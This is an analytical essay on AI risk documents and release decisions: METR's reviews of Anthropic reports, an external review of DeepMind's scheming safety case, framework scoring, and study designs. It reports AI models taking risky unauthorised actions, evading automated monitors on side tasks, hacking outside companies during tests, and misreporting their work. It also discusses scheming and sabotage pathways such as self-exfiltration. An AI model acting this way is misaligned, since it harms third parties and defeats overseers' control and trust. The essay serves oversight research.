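The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. The company relied mainly on a small survey of its staff and made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

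Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR then withdrew two significant and six minor objections. METR had significant doubts about the February version's claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, partly because the company had considered only one stage of training as a likely source of them. By March its doubts were minor. Most of the withdrawn objections concerned missing or unclear reasoning, so the revisions probably improved the argument without making the model safer. Similarly, about nine in ten of the offshore oil regulator's sampled notes improved only the paperwork.

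### Sixteen employees and a box marked "unlikely"

METR's next review focused on a survey of Anthropic's staff. In February 2026 Anthropic published a broader risk report, with a section on the danger that a model might automate research and development. The company concluded that the risk of a catastrophe arising in this way from Opus 4.6, or from any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the relevant tests that those tests could no longer show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey, which covered 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

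METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, argues that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees, and the most reassuring answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have ticked this box, and Anthropic could truthfully have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. It could have reported the same if they had all put the chance at 0.1 per cent. In the previous section's worked example, release stopped being worthwhile above 9.1 per cent, so an answer covering everything from 0 to 50 per cent would not have told the executive whether the chance was above or below that figure.

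Five of the 16 had at first given more worrying answers. Three said the model would probably meet the threshold within the three months, and two said it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anybody, and it rated the issue as minor.

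This seems too lenient. A company that follows up only on the alarming answers can catch only the mistakes that overstate the risk. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon made a similar mistake when they questioned only the bad pressure readings. The five employees may have misunderstood the question, but some of the other eleven may have too, and Anthropic could have checked by asking them the same follow-up questions.

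One of the five respondents never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR repeated the mistake in its March review, which said that all five had changed their answers to no. After learning more, METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in the original version of its May review.

METR had several other reasons for doubting the survey and the argument built on it:

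- The survey's opening line told employees that it would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a danger level in Anthropic's safety framework. The heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged people towards a reassuring answer.
- METR's own trials with software developers had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.
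- Full automation isn't necessary for the danger. If a model ran every experiment and people only chose the direction of the research, progress could still speed up enormously.
- Anthropic assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this likely but wanted an argument for it.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model, so METR's agreement in May does not show that the written case was strong enough in February.

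METR published an updated review alongside the original. Assuming that Anthropic would correct its account of the missing answer, METR dropped one significant and one minor issue and no longer faulted the presentation of the evidence. It did not change its verdict on the argument. Anthropic could correct the miscount by rewriting a sentence, but it would need a new survey to find out whether its employees meant 40 per cent or 0.1 per cent. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", asking more people and wording the questions more neutrally.

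Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review, although METR was free to say it was conducting them. The May review was still published with its unfavourable verdict intact, but reviewers may soften their wording if they hope to get access again. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove only sensitive information.

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept automated research at "low", but with less confidence because its best tests of automated research had saturated. It also retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing that it had overlooked a gap in a classifier (an automatic filter) for eleven months. METR had not reviewed the February report's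 sections on such weapons. A favourable review of one section is therefore no reason to trust the others, although a reviewer might well have missed the gap too.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) pointed out that a trust that helps oversee Anthropic had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR, meanwhile, had begun to write its own risk assessments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

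### A safety case that depends on an analogy

DeepMind's 2025 safety case covers the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The argument has two steps. First, a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a very skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. Second, tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both steps are right, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals are.

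Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had far less access than METR. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out the argument clearly and publishing its tests, which made the review possible.

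The safety case does not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described it as harm on a scale that affects humanity and left it to society to set the exact threshold. The reviewers needed a definition for their assessment, so they counted harm as severe if a single incident caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

In the first step of its argument, DeepMind took as a premise that people under a company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. It described its support for the premise as "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues, however, found only a short paragraph asserting that such oversight had been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees, and they called this an intuitive analogy.

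The reviewers also offered counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, whereas its safety case is about deliberate sabotage. The Knight Capital loss is also too small to count as severe by the reviewers' own definition. But the CrowdStrike outage shows that ordinary oversight can fail to stop a single change from doing enormous damage, which casts doubt on the premise as DeepMind stated it.

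For the second step, the reviewers assessed the diagnostic value of the test results by asking whether they would be more likely if the model lacked the abilities than if it had them. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim the safety case depends on, that the model lacked them in real use.

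The reviewers decided against publishing numerical ratios because the estimates would have been very subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did this part said it made them think harder about the evidence, but they did not find the results directly useful. Anyone who applies the previous section's method to a real document will probably also find that it raises good questions but produces numbers that may not deserve much trust.

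Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the safety case was only research, many of its gaps are forgivable, and the reviewers applied a stricter standard than it was written to meet.

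The reviewers had biases too. They set out to show that the system was unsafe. Leveson recommends this as a remedy for confirmation bias, but it can produce the opposite bias. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, also helped create the review method that the paper reports as successful. DeepMind published both the argument and the tests, so readers can judge most of the objections for themselves.

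The team members each read the safety case alone before the structured work began, and they noticed many of the main problems then. The more experienced members noticed more. A company or regulator with little time could therefore get a good part of the benefit by having a few experienced people read a document independently and compare notes.

### Do AI safety cases resemble the originals?

Some of the gaps in DeepMind's document may be typical of AI safety cases in general. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that research on AI safety cases has moved a long way from established practice. Supporters often recommend safety cases for AI because other dangerous industries use them, but that reasoning works only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods.

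The biggest difference between safety cases in AI and in other industries is timing. In other industries, engineers are supposed to start a safety case early in development and maintain it until the system goes out of use. AI researchers have mostly treated it as an argument to make once the model exists. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not only because nothing went wrong in testing. A developer that starts a safety case after training can no longer use it to change how the model is trained.

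The reviewers also think that AI researchers define hazards too loosely. Many AI safety cases cover only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A model that pursues the wrong goal might cause small harms in one setting and a catastrophe in another, so it is unclear when that fault counts as a hazard. The reviewers warn that this could lead to "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision.

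This criticism is persuasive but limited, because departing from established practice is a fault only if that practice works. Habli, one of the three authors, had earlier described the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. Some departures may also be unavoidable, since Ziosi and colleagues point out that most existing standards for managing AI risk predate today's general-purpose models. Much of the work that Feakins and colleagues criticise consists of sketches and templates, which may differ from what a company would write for a real decision.

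### Frameworks that leave the answer open

A risk document can't be much clearer than the standard it applies. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and their reasons for each score.

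Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best commitment on each criterion from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, so developers could improve a great deal by adopting one another's commitments.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
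| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable definition. Many frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Such wording lets decision-makers act on their presumptions, however good the risk report is.

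The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, not what they do. A short framework would score badly even if the developer were careful, and a careless developer could raise its score by writing more. The researchers checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. They took their criteria from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was one of the scorers. A low score is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't hold a company to its framework than that the company makes bad decisions.

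### Four questions for any risk document

Readers without private access can't catch errors like the miscounted survey answer, which was discovered only because METR could ask Anthropic about it. But these reviews suggest four questions that anyone can ask about a published document.

- What decision is it for? The document should identify the options, such as public release or internal use, and who chooses between them. In DeepMind's case even "internal deployment" was ambiguous, since it could have meant one laboratory or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
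- What harm does it cover? A good definition gives a scale and a cause, for example more than 100 deaths from an incident in which the model acted against its instructions. It should also be clear which harms the writers left out, because a reader may otherwise take "safe from scheming" to mean "safe".
- What evidence could have come out otherwise, and what would the company have done then? Look for a specific result that would have changed the conclusion, preferably one that the company wrote down before testing.
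- When does it expire? DeepMind expected its argument to cover immediate successors to the model for about four months, but did not tie this to anything measurable. Developers are constantly trying to make models better at planning and more aware of their circumstances, because customers want this, and an argument that a model lacks such abilities gets weaker as they succeed. A date is therefore not enough. The document should also list the events that would reopen the question, such as a jump in test scores, access to new tools or a wider group of users.

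## How to trace a document's effect on an AI release decision

A risk document can answer all four of those questions well and still have no influence on the release. The deciders may have made up their minds before they read it, or something else may have persuaded them. Five further questions help to trace what a document did in a particular case:

1. Was the document finished before the decision? A later document can explain a decision but can't have caused it. The date that counts is when the deciders could read a draft, which may be well before publication.
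2. Was the threshold fixed in advance? A company that picks its standard after seeing the results can pick one that gives the answer it wants. It can also change an old standard shortly before it would apply.
3. What did the document find? Deciders learn nothing from a finding they already knew about.
4. What changed? The comparison is with the earlier plan, and it includes safeguards, timing and who gets access.
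5. What else could explain the change? Candidates include an accident, a rival's release, bad press and staff who had already been arguing for caution.

Rival explanations matter because developers often hold back a model when several things have gone wrong at once. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a company delays 50 per cent of its releases after a public scandal, and 60 per cent when there is also a worrying risk document. Five of every six delays that follow both would have happened without the document.

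### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published its report on the model's sabotage risk five days later. The report could still have influenced the release decision, because some version of it already existed. Anthropic wrote in the release-day edition of its *System Card* (2026) that it had "prepared" the report and would publish it shortly after the launch. METR (2026) reviewed two versions, both dated after the release (11 February and 3 March).

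Anthropic, however, names other documents in its account of the decision. Its specialist teams summarised their tests in a Capabilities Report, and an internal Alignment Stress Testing team criticised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, received both and decided which safety level the model required. The Capabilities Report is therefore the place to start when asking whether written analysis affected this release. A company may also write different documents for different readers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another for its real decisions.

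Anthropic's framework set a threshold in advance, requiring extra safeguards for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic had also set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out this ability. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores, but Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, relying mainly on qualitative impressions and on the staff survey that METR later criticised. Its rules allowed this, because a high score only removed the easy way of clearing the model. However, the company was then relying on judgement just when the fixed threshold might have started to constrain its decision.

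Reaching the scores led Anthropic to write the sabotage report, partly because the company was unsure whether the model had crossed the danger level. The report resembles the argument that Anthropic's framework would have required if the model had crossed that level. Reaching the scores did not visibly change the release.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking the user and had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) highlighted the sabotage report's finding that the model had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests where it operated a computer. Anthropic wrote in the system card that none of the increases in misbehaviour "rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment". It released the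 model under ASL-3, the standard it had applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* may be more relevant to the decision to give staff access to Opus 4.6 than to the decision to release it to the public. Most of the report's eight routes to catastrophe involve use of the model inside the company, where Anthropic expected a substantial part of the risk to lie. But staff were using the model before the public was, and the system card shows only that the report existed by launch day. To inform the decision about staff access, the report would have had to be ready earlier.

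In March and again in May, METR (2026) based some of its confidence in Anthropic's conclusion on weeks of public use, which the people deciding on release could not have seen.

### Two models with restricted access

Anthropic gave only limited access to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter critical of the company, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. If those dates are right, this is the longest hold among the cases here.

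The hold is hard to connect to a document. Anthropic's broad risk report of February 2026 is unlikely to have been the reason, because it covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). If Anthropic was worried about hacking, its framework could not have settled the question either. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, the framework had no formal threshold for cyber risks at any level, and Opus 4.6 had already saturated the company's cyber tests. Amodei also gave his account months later, when he had a reputation to defend. And a developer short of computing power might have restricted a new model anyway.

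Written analysis seems more likely to have affected the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because the threshold and the finding both came before the restrictions. OpenAI defined its Critical level in April 2025, placed Astra at that level in September 2026, and then released the model with restricted cyber features.

There are still two reasons to doubt the framework's effect. OpenAI was revising it in August, so its executives may not have been working from the April 2025 rules. And in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, after which a company might well restrict a model that was good at hacking even if it had no framework. It would help most to know what OpenAI had planned to offer Astra's customers before the break-in. If it had always meant to keep the strongest cyber features for vetted users, the Critical rating may have changed very little.

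### GPT-6.1 Astra and "the bar"

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. Jain also described a trade-off in which models that take great care not to exceed their instructions may give up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models, so OpenAI lost a real benefit by holding it back.

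Tests seem to have changed this decision, so it is stronger evidence for testing than for risk documents. Jain explained the decision by how the model behaved and didn't mention a written analysis. OpenAI also hasn't published the "bar" as a number, so outsiders can't check whether it set the bar before seeing the results.

The company was also under a lot of pressure. Days earlier, it had disclosed that its models had accessed public information on two US government websites, and President Trump was due to meet executives from several AI companies the next day. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. These explanations could all be true. The researchers presumably had test results, and after a summer of agents exceeding their instructions, the executives may have been unwilling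 to accept a fault they would have tolerated in the spring. If so, the tests revealed the fault, and the earlier incidents lowered the amount of evidence of danger the company needed before it would stop.

### What Anthropic paused in November

On 30 November 2026 several news outlets reported that Anthropic was delaying its next model. Some of them, including Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, presented this as a delay to a release. But the essay by Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described three separate measures:

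- Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, so there was no finished model to release.
- It had paused the general release of some new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.
- It had limited employees' use of another frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

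Only the second and third are release decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on both, but reports the six weeks as a delay to the release.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph on pretraining, in which Amodei wrote that the company had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time", and that no incident had prompted the delay. By this account, Anthropic raised its standard for how safe it must be before training begins above the level it then met, so it could stop without discovering anything new about a model. The pause may have been a very good decision, but it is not an example of a risk document changing a decision.

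The delay also predated the essay. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it had chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month". The newsletter argues that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, but that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

The changes to staffing and security are more concrete than the dates. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also built restricted computing clusters and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and would make up for part of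 the lost time.

The delay could have several other causes. Nolan points to growing criticism from the AI safety community. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the later stages of training, which would make the pause part of a natural cycle. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on such a blatant deception. The delay does not seem to have worried investors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy the stock then.

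A document is more likely to have influenced the pause on general release. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Three months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed the eleven-month classifier gap in its August risk report. Writing that report could have led staff to test the other classifiers harder, find them too weak, and hold back the models that depended on them. If so, the report improved the decision. But engineers could just as easily have found the weakness in routine testing, and the order of events fits either explanation.

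### The cases side by side

The GPT-6 Astra case comes closest to a full chain of steps from a threshold to a changed decision. But an outsider cannot show, in any of the cases, that a particular passage in a document changed what the company did.

| Case | Document finished first? | Threshold fixed in advance? | Main finding | What changed | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Capabilities Report, yes; some version of the sabotage report existed by launch | Yes, but the model roughly reached it and judgement decided | Below the danger level, with some riskier behaviour | Nothing visible in the release | None needed |
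| Claude Mythos Preview | Not known | None for cyber risks in February 2026 | Not known | About four months' hold, by Amodei's account | Limited computing power |
| GPT-6 Astra | Evaluations came first; the role of any document is unclear | Yes, in April 2025 | Critical cyber capability | Restricted cyber features | The Hugging Face break-in |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No known document | Not publicly | Did not stay within its authorisation well enough | Planned public release held back | Earlier incidents, political pressure |
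| Anthropic's pause on general release | The August risk report may have come first, with no known link | Not publicly | Misuse classifiers too weak | Some launches postponed | Routine testing, outside criticism |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No known document | No, the company raised its standard and then delayed | Security and alignment below the new standard | Training moved to January, staff moved to safety work | Outside criticism, a natural break in training |

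### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

If a threshold becomes inconvenient, a company can change it instead of the release. On 24 February 2026, 19 days after it released Opus 4.6, Anthropic put a rewritten version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect. In the old version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new one, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

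The reason was competition. A company that stops alone may fall behind, and if its rivals are less careful, the world may be no safer. Amodei still took a similar view in November, when he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Some supporters of these frameworks hoped voluntary standards would spread through the industry and later become the basis for regulation. They had never expected the frameworks to make one company stop alone.

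This is a serious argument, but it applied just as well when Anthropic made the pledge, since it had competitors then too. By 2026, however, keeping the pledge was more likely to require a sacrifice. Anthropic had just warned in the Opus 4.6 system card that "confidently ruling out" its next danger levels was becoming increasingly difficult. A sceptic would expect a company to drop a commitment at about this point. A defender would answer that this is also when a company learns that its old thresholds are hard to measure, and that the rewrite made regular risk reports central to the framework. thezvi, who had been sceptical of these reports, came to value them because Anthropic used the August one to disclose alarming things that it didn't have to.

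There had been a similar change before. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 level by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released its first ASL-3 model without defining ASL-4 in the promised detail. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had revised the system in October 2024, and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. A reader who looked only at the version in force on release day would have seen a company following its rules. Answering the second tracing question properly therefore requires reading the earlier versions too.

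Anthropic's pledge to pause may have mattered less than either side supposes. If Amodei's account of Mythos is right, Anthropic was holding back a model in the same month that it dropped the pledge. In the autumn it delayed pretraining even though the new policy was looser. Because a company can act more cautiously than its rules require, or abandon a strict rule once it becomes too burdensome, its framework is poor evidence of what it will do. A strict public rule does, however, make it easier for others to object when the company departs from it.

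### Did the documents foresee the July intrusions?

In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three unnamed outside organisations during tests. According to KTVU, Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration that had let its model reach the internet. On 18 September, only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May. The model had guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

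Anthropic's documents from February describe some of the factors in the three break-ins, and their admissions look perceptive now. The Opus 4.6 system card reported that the model could take risky actions without permission and that it showed hacking abilities sooner than staff had expected. The sabotage report said that automatic monitors did not cover every internal use, that nobody had tested them from end to end, and that Anthropic was not confident staff would report every important kind of bad behaviour. Anthropic identified the break-ins by going back through 141,000 evaluation runs, which is consistent with nobody having noticed them at the time.

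The route taken in July is harder to find in the sabotage report. Its overview defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with that organisation's own systems or decisions, but the victims in July were other organisations. The eight main pathways include hidden flaws in code, poisoned training data and a model copying itself to an outside server, but none of their titles describes a break-in at an unrelated company during a test. Anthropic offered the eight as representative examples and included a section on other pathways, so the titles alone don't show that it had overlooked the possibility.

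Anthropic did worry about its tests, but its concern was that they might give wrong answers. Staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the company's evaluation software under time pressure, and the company noted that a misaligned model could use such an opportunity to distort the results. The July disclosures showed that running a test could also cause damage. Four developers had the same kind of accident, which suggests that they all presumed their test environments would contain their models.

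By June, before the disclosures, Amodei had written that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind" biological ones. He was right in general terms, but the warning was too broad to lead an engineer to check whether a test machine had an internet connection.

The intrusions do not refute the "very low" rating, which covered only the chance that misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 would substantially enable a catastrophe. These break-ins were not catastrophes, and a break-in by a later model would be outside the rating's scope. A reader in February could still have taken "very low" as a broader reassurance about models acting without permission, which the report had not given.

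### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic still rated misalignment risk "very low" when it released Claude Opus 5. It raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report, before releasing Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The argument in the February sabotage report suggests two reasons why such a rating would rise.

More capable models would weaken part of Anthropic's argument even if they never misbehaved. As in its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic relied partly on its model's limited abilities, which it thought made fairly modest monitoring sufficient. It warned that a substantial change in any of the main supports for its argument could substantially raise the risk.

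Anthropic had also relied on experience with earlier models, which had been in wide use without significant warning signs of coherent, dangerous goals. It wrote that it could not use this argument for all future models, because the argument depended on that clean record. Three break-ins make the record less reassuring, though they don't prove dangerous goals, since a model may attack a real company because it believes the company is part of the exercise.

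If capability was the main reason, Anthropic was updating its estimate as its models changed, which is what a risk report is for. If the break-ins were the main reason, the company learned from them and recorded the lesson in the report. Anthropic may also have been correcting past optimism, since the same report retroactively raised a rating for chemical and biological weapons. The labels don't show which of these explanations apply, and they don't show how much the estimate changed, because neither "very low" nor "low" comes with a number.

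The higher rating did not stop Anthropic from releasing Opus 5.5 within weeks. The company may have added safeguards that justified the release, or "low" may have been well within what it would accept. But a rating can constrain a company only if it has decided beforehand which rating would be too high.

### False alarms and quiet repairs

A delayed release can look like a success for safety even if the model was harmless. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes how he ordered more tests, although competitors were rushing to release their own models and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable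 than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

This was probably a good decision. The tests could have confirmed the concern, and a week was a short time to spend checking. But the concern was wrong, and people know this only because the company finished the tests and released the model. If Anthropic had withheld it, people would now think the company had prevented a disaster. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody can confirm that an unreleased model would have been safe in public, so needless holds are much harder to identify than reckless releases.

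Quiet improvements make a report's effect look smaller than it was. Like the offshore operators, an engineer who expects scrutiny may fix a faulty monitor before describing it in a risk report, and an outsider may then conclude that writing the report changed nothing. The public heard about Anthropic's 18,000 security fixes because Amodei chose to mention them in an essay. Companies have good reasons to announce a costly pause but few to disclose that a safeguard was broken until recently, so the public record probably overstates the importance of dramatic pauses relative to ordinary repairs.

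## How to collect better evidence

The public record of AI releases rarely includes what decision-makers believed before they read a risk document, so it is hard to tell what the document changed. Researchers could count accidents instead. If developers with good documents cause fewer accidents, the documents probably work, but this comparison could take decades.

### Why counting accidents is too slow

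Suppose developers make 30 major releases and none of them causes a severe event. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, deal with the same problem in small medical studies where no patient has come to harm. If each release independently has a chance π of causing a severe event, the chance of n clean releases is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives an upper limit for π:

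π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 9.5 per cent when n = 30.

Even if almost one release in ten caused a severe event, a run of 30 clean releases would still happen one time in twenty. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication approximate the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate as 3/n, where n is the number of operations so far. For severe events, the exact limit would fall below 1 per cent only after 299 clean releases.

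The upper limit is not a best estimate, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as one may backfire. In the earlier worked example, release stopped being worthwhile when the chance of danger rose above 9.1 per cent. A developer with 30 clean releases that used the upper limit of 9.5 per cent would therefore withhold its next model. If it had started by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, its best estimate would be about 3.1 per cent. Another standard way of representing ignorance gives 1.6 per cent.

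Winkler and his colleagues recommend basing the starting estimate on all available information instead. For AI, that includes the likelihood that the next model will be more capable than the previous 30, which makes their clean record less reassuring than the formula implies.

It is even harder to show that one group of releases is safer than another. Suppose risk documents halve the chance of a severe event, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

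(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300 releases.

If twelve developers each made ten major releases a year, the study would take almost 40 years. Half of the releases would also have to go ahead without risk documents, which the new laws make difficult.

### The missing outcomes of withheld models

Even a very long study would not reveal what withheld models would have done in public. Suppose a company's written risk analyses lead it to withhold 10 models out of 100, and the 90 it releases cause no trouble. The accident record would be the same whether the analyses prevented ten disasters or kept ten harmless, useful products from the public for no benefit.

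A developer that withholds a model doesn't find out whether releasing it would have caused harm. A bank with a similar problem can lend to a few applicants it would normally reject and see whether they repay, but a developer can't responsibly release models it believes to be dangerous. It can still recover some of the missing information by continuing to test the withheld model, giving a small group of vetted users access, or watching what happens if a rival releases something similar. This evidence is imperfect, since vetted users are unlikely to attempt the worst misuse and a rival's model may have different safeguards.

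The six designs below measure outcomes that occur sooner than disasters, such as a changed decision or a missed error. Habli and colleagues argue that progress will come from a programme of such studies, each testing or refining an explanation of how safety cases work. For example, a study might find that safety cases help only when their writers expect a regulator to review them rigorously.

### Asking the deciders before and after they read

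The cheapest study is probably to ask each decision-maker the same two questions twice: how likely the model is to cause a defined harm if the company releases it as planned, and which option they would choose today. They answer alone, once before they see any draft of the risk document and again after they read the final version but before they discuss it. The researcher measures how far their probabilities moved and counts how many choices changed.

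A third question at the start would help: what would you choose if the document reported a serious problem? Without it, the study would wrongly count a sound check of a safe model as useless.

Doctors have used a similar design to study medical scans. Pandharipande and colleagues asked emergency physicians for their leading diagnosis before and after a CT scan (*CT in the Emergency Department*, 2016). The diagnosis changed for 51 per cent of patients with abdominal pain, 42 per cent with chest pain or breathing trouble, and 24 per cent with headaches. This is good evidence that the scans influenced the doctors, but it is not good evidence that the patients recovered better.

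The main flaw is the same for AI, because executives who change their minds may switch to a worse decision. Something other than the risk analysis might also have changed their minds, such as a rival's launch between the two sets of answers. Collecting the two sets close together reduces this problem. Executives who know that researchers are watching may also give a first answer that makes them look open-minded.

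### Giving one model to two teams

In this design, two teams receive the same model, access and question, and have no contact until both have submitted a risk document. The main measure is whether their estimates fall on the same side of the company's limit. If they don't, the researcher traces the disagreement to a particular test or assumption.

The European chemical-plant exercises compared teams in this way, and social scientists have done so too. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Someone who read only one of these analyses might have thought it conclusive.

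Cost is the biggest obstacle to having two teams assess the same system. Habli and colleagues point out that one safety assessment is already expensive, so senior managers are unlikely to approve a second. A cheaper version would give both teams the same test results and ask them only to estimate the remaining risk. This would show how much the estimate depends on the analyst, but it could not reveal a bad test, because both teams would rely on it. Even if both teams did full assessments, they might agree only because they made the same assumption.

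### Planting errors for reviewers to find

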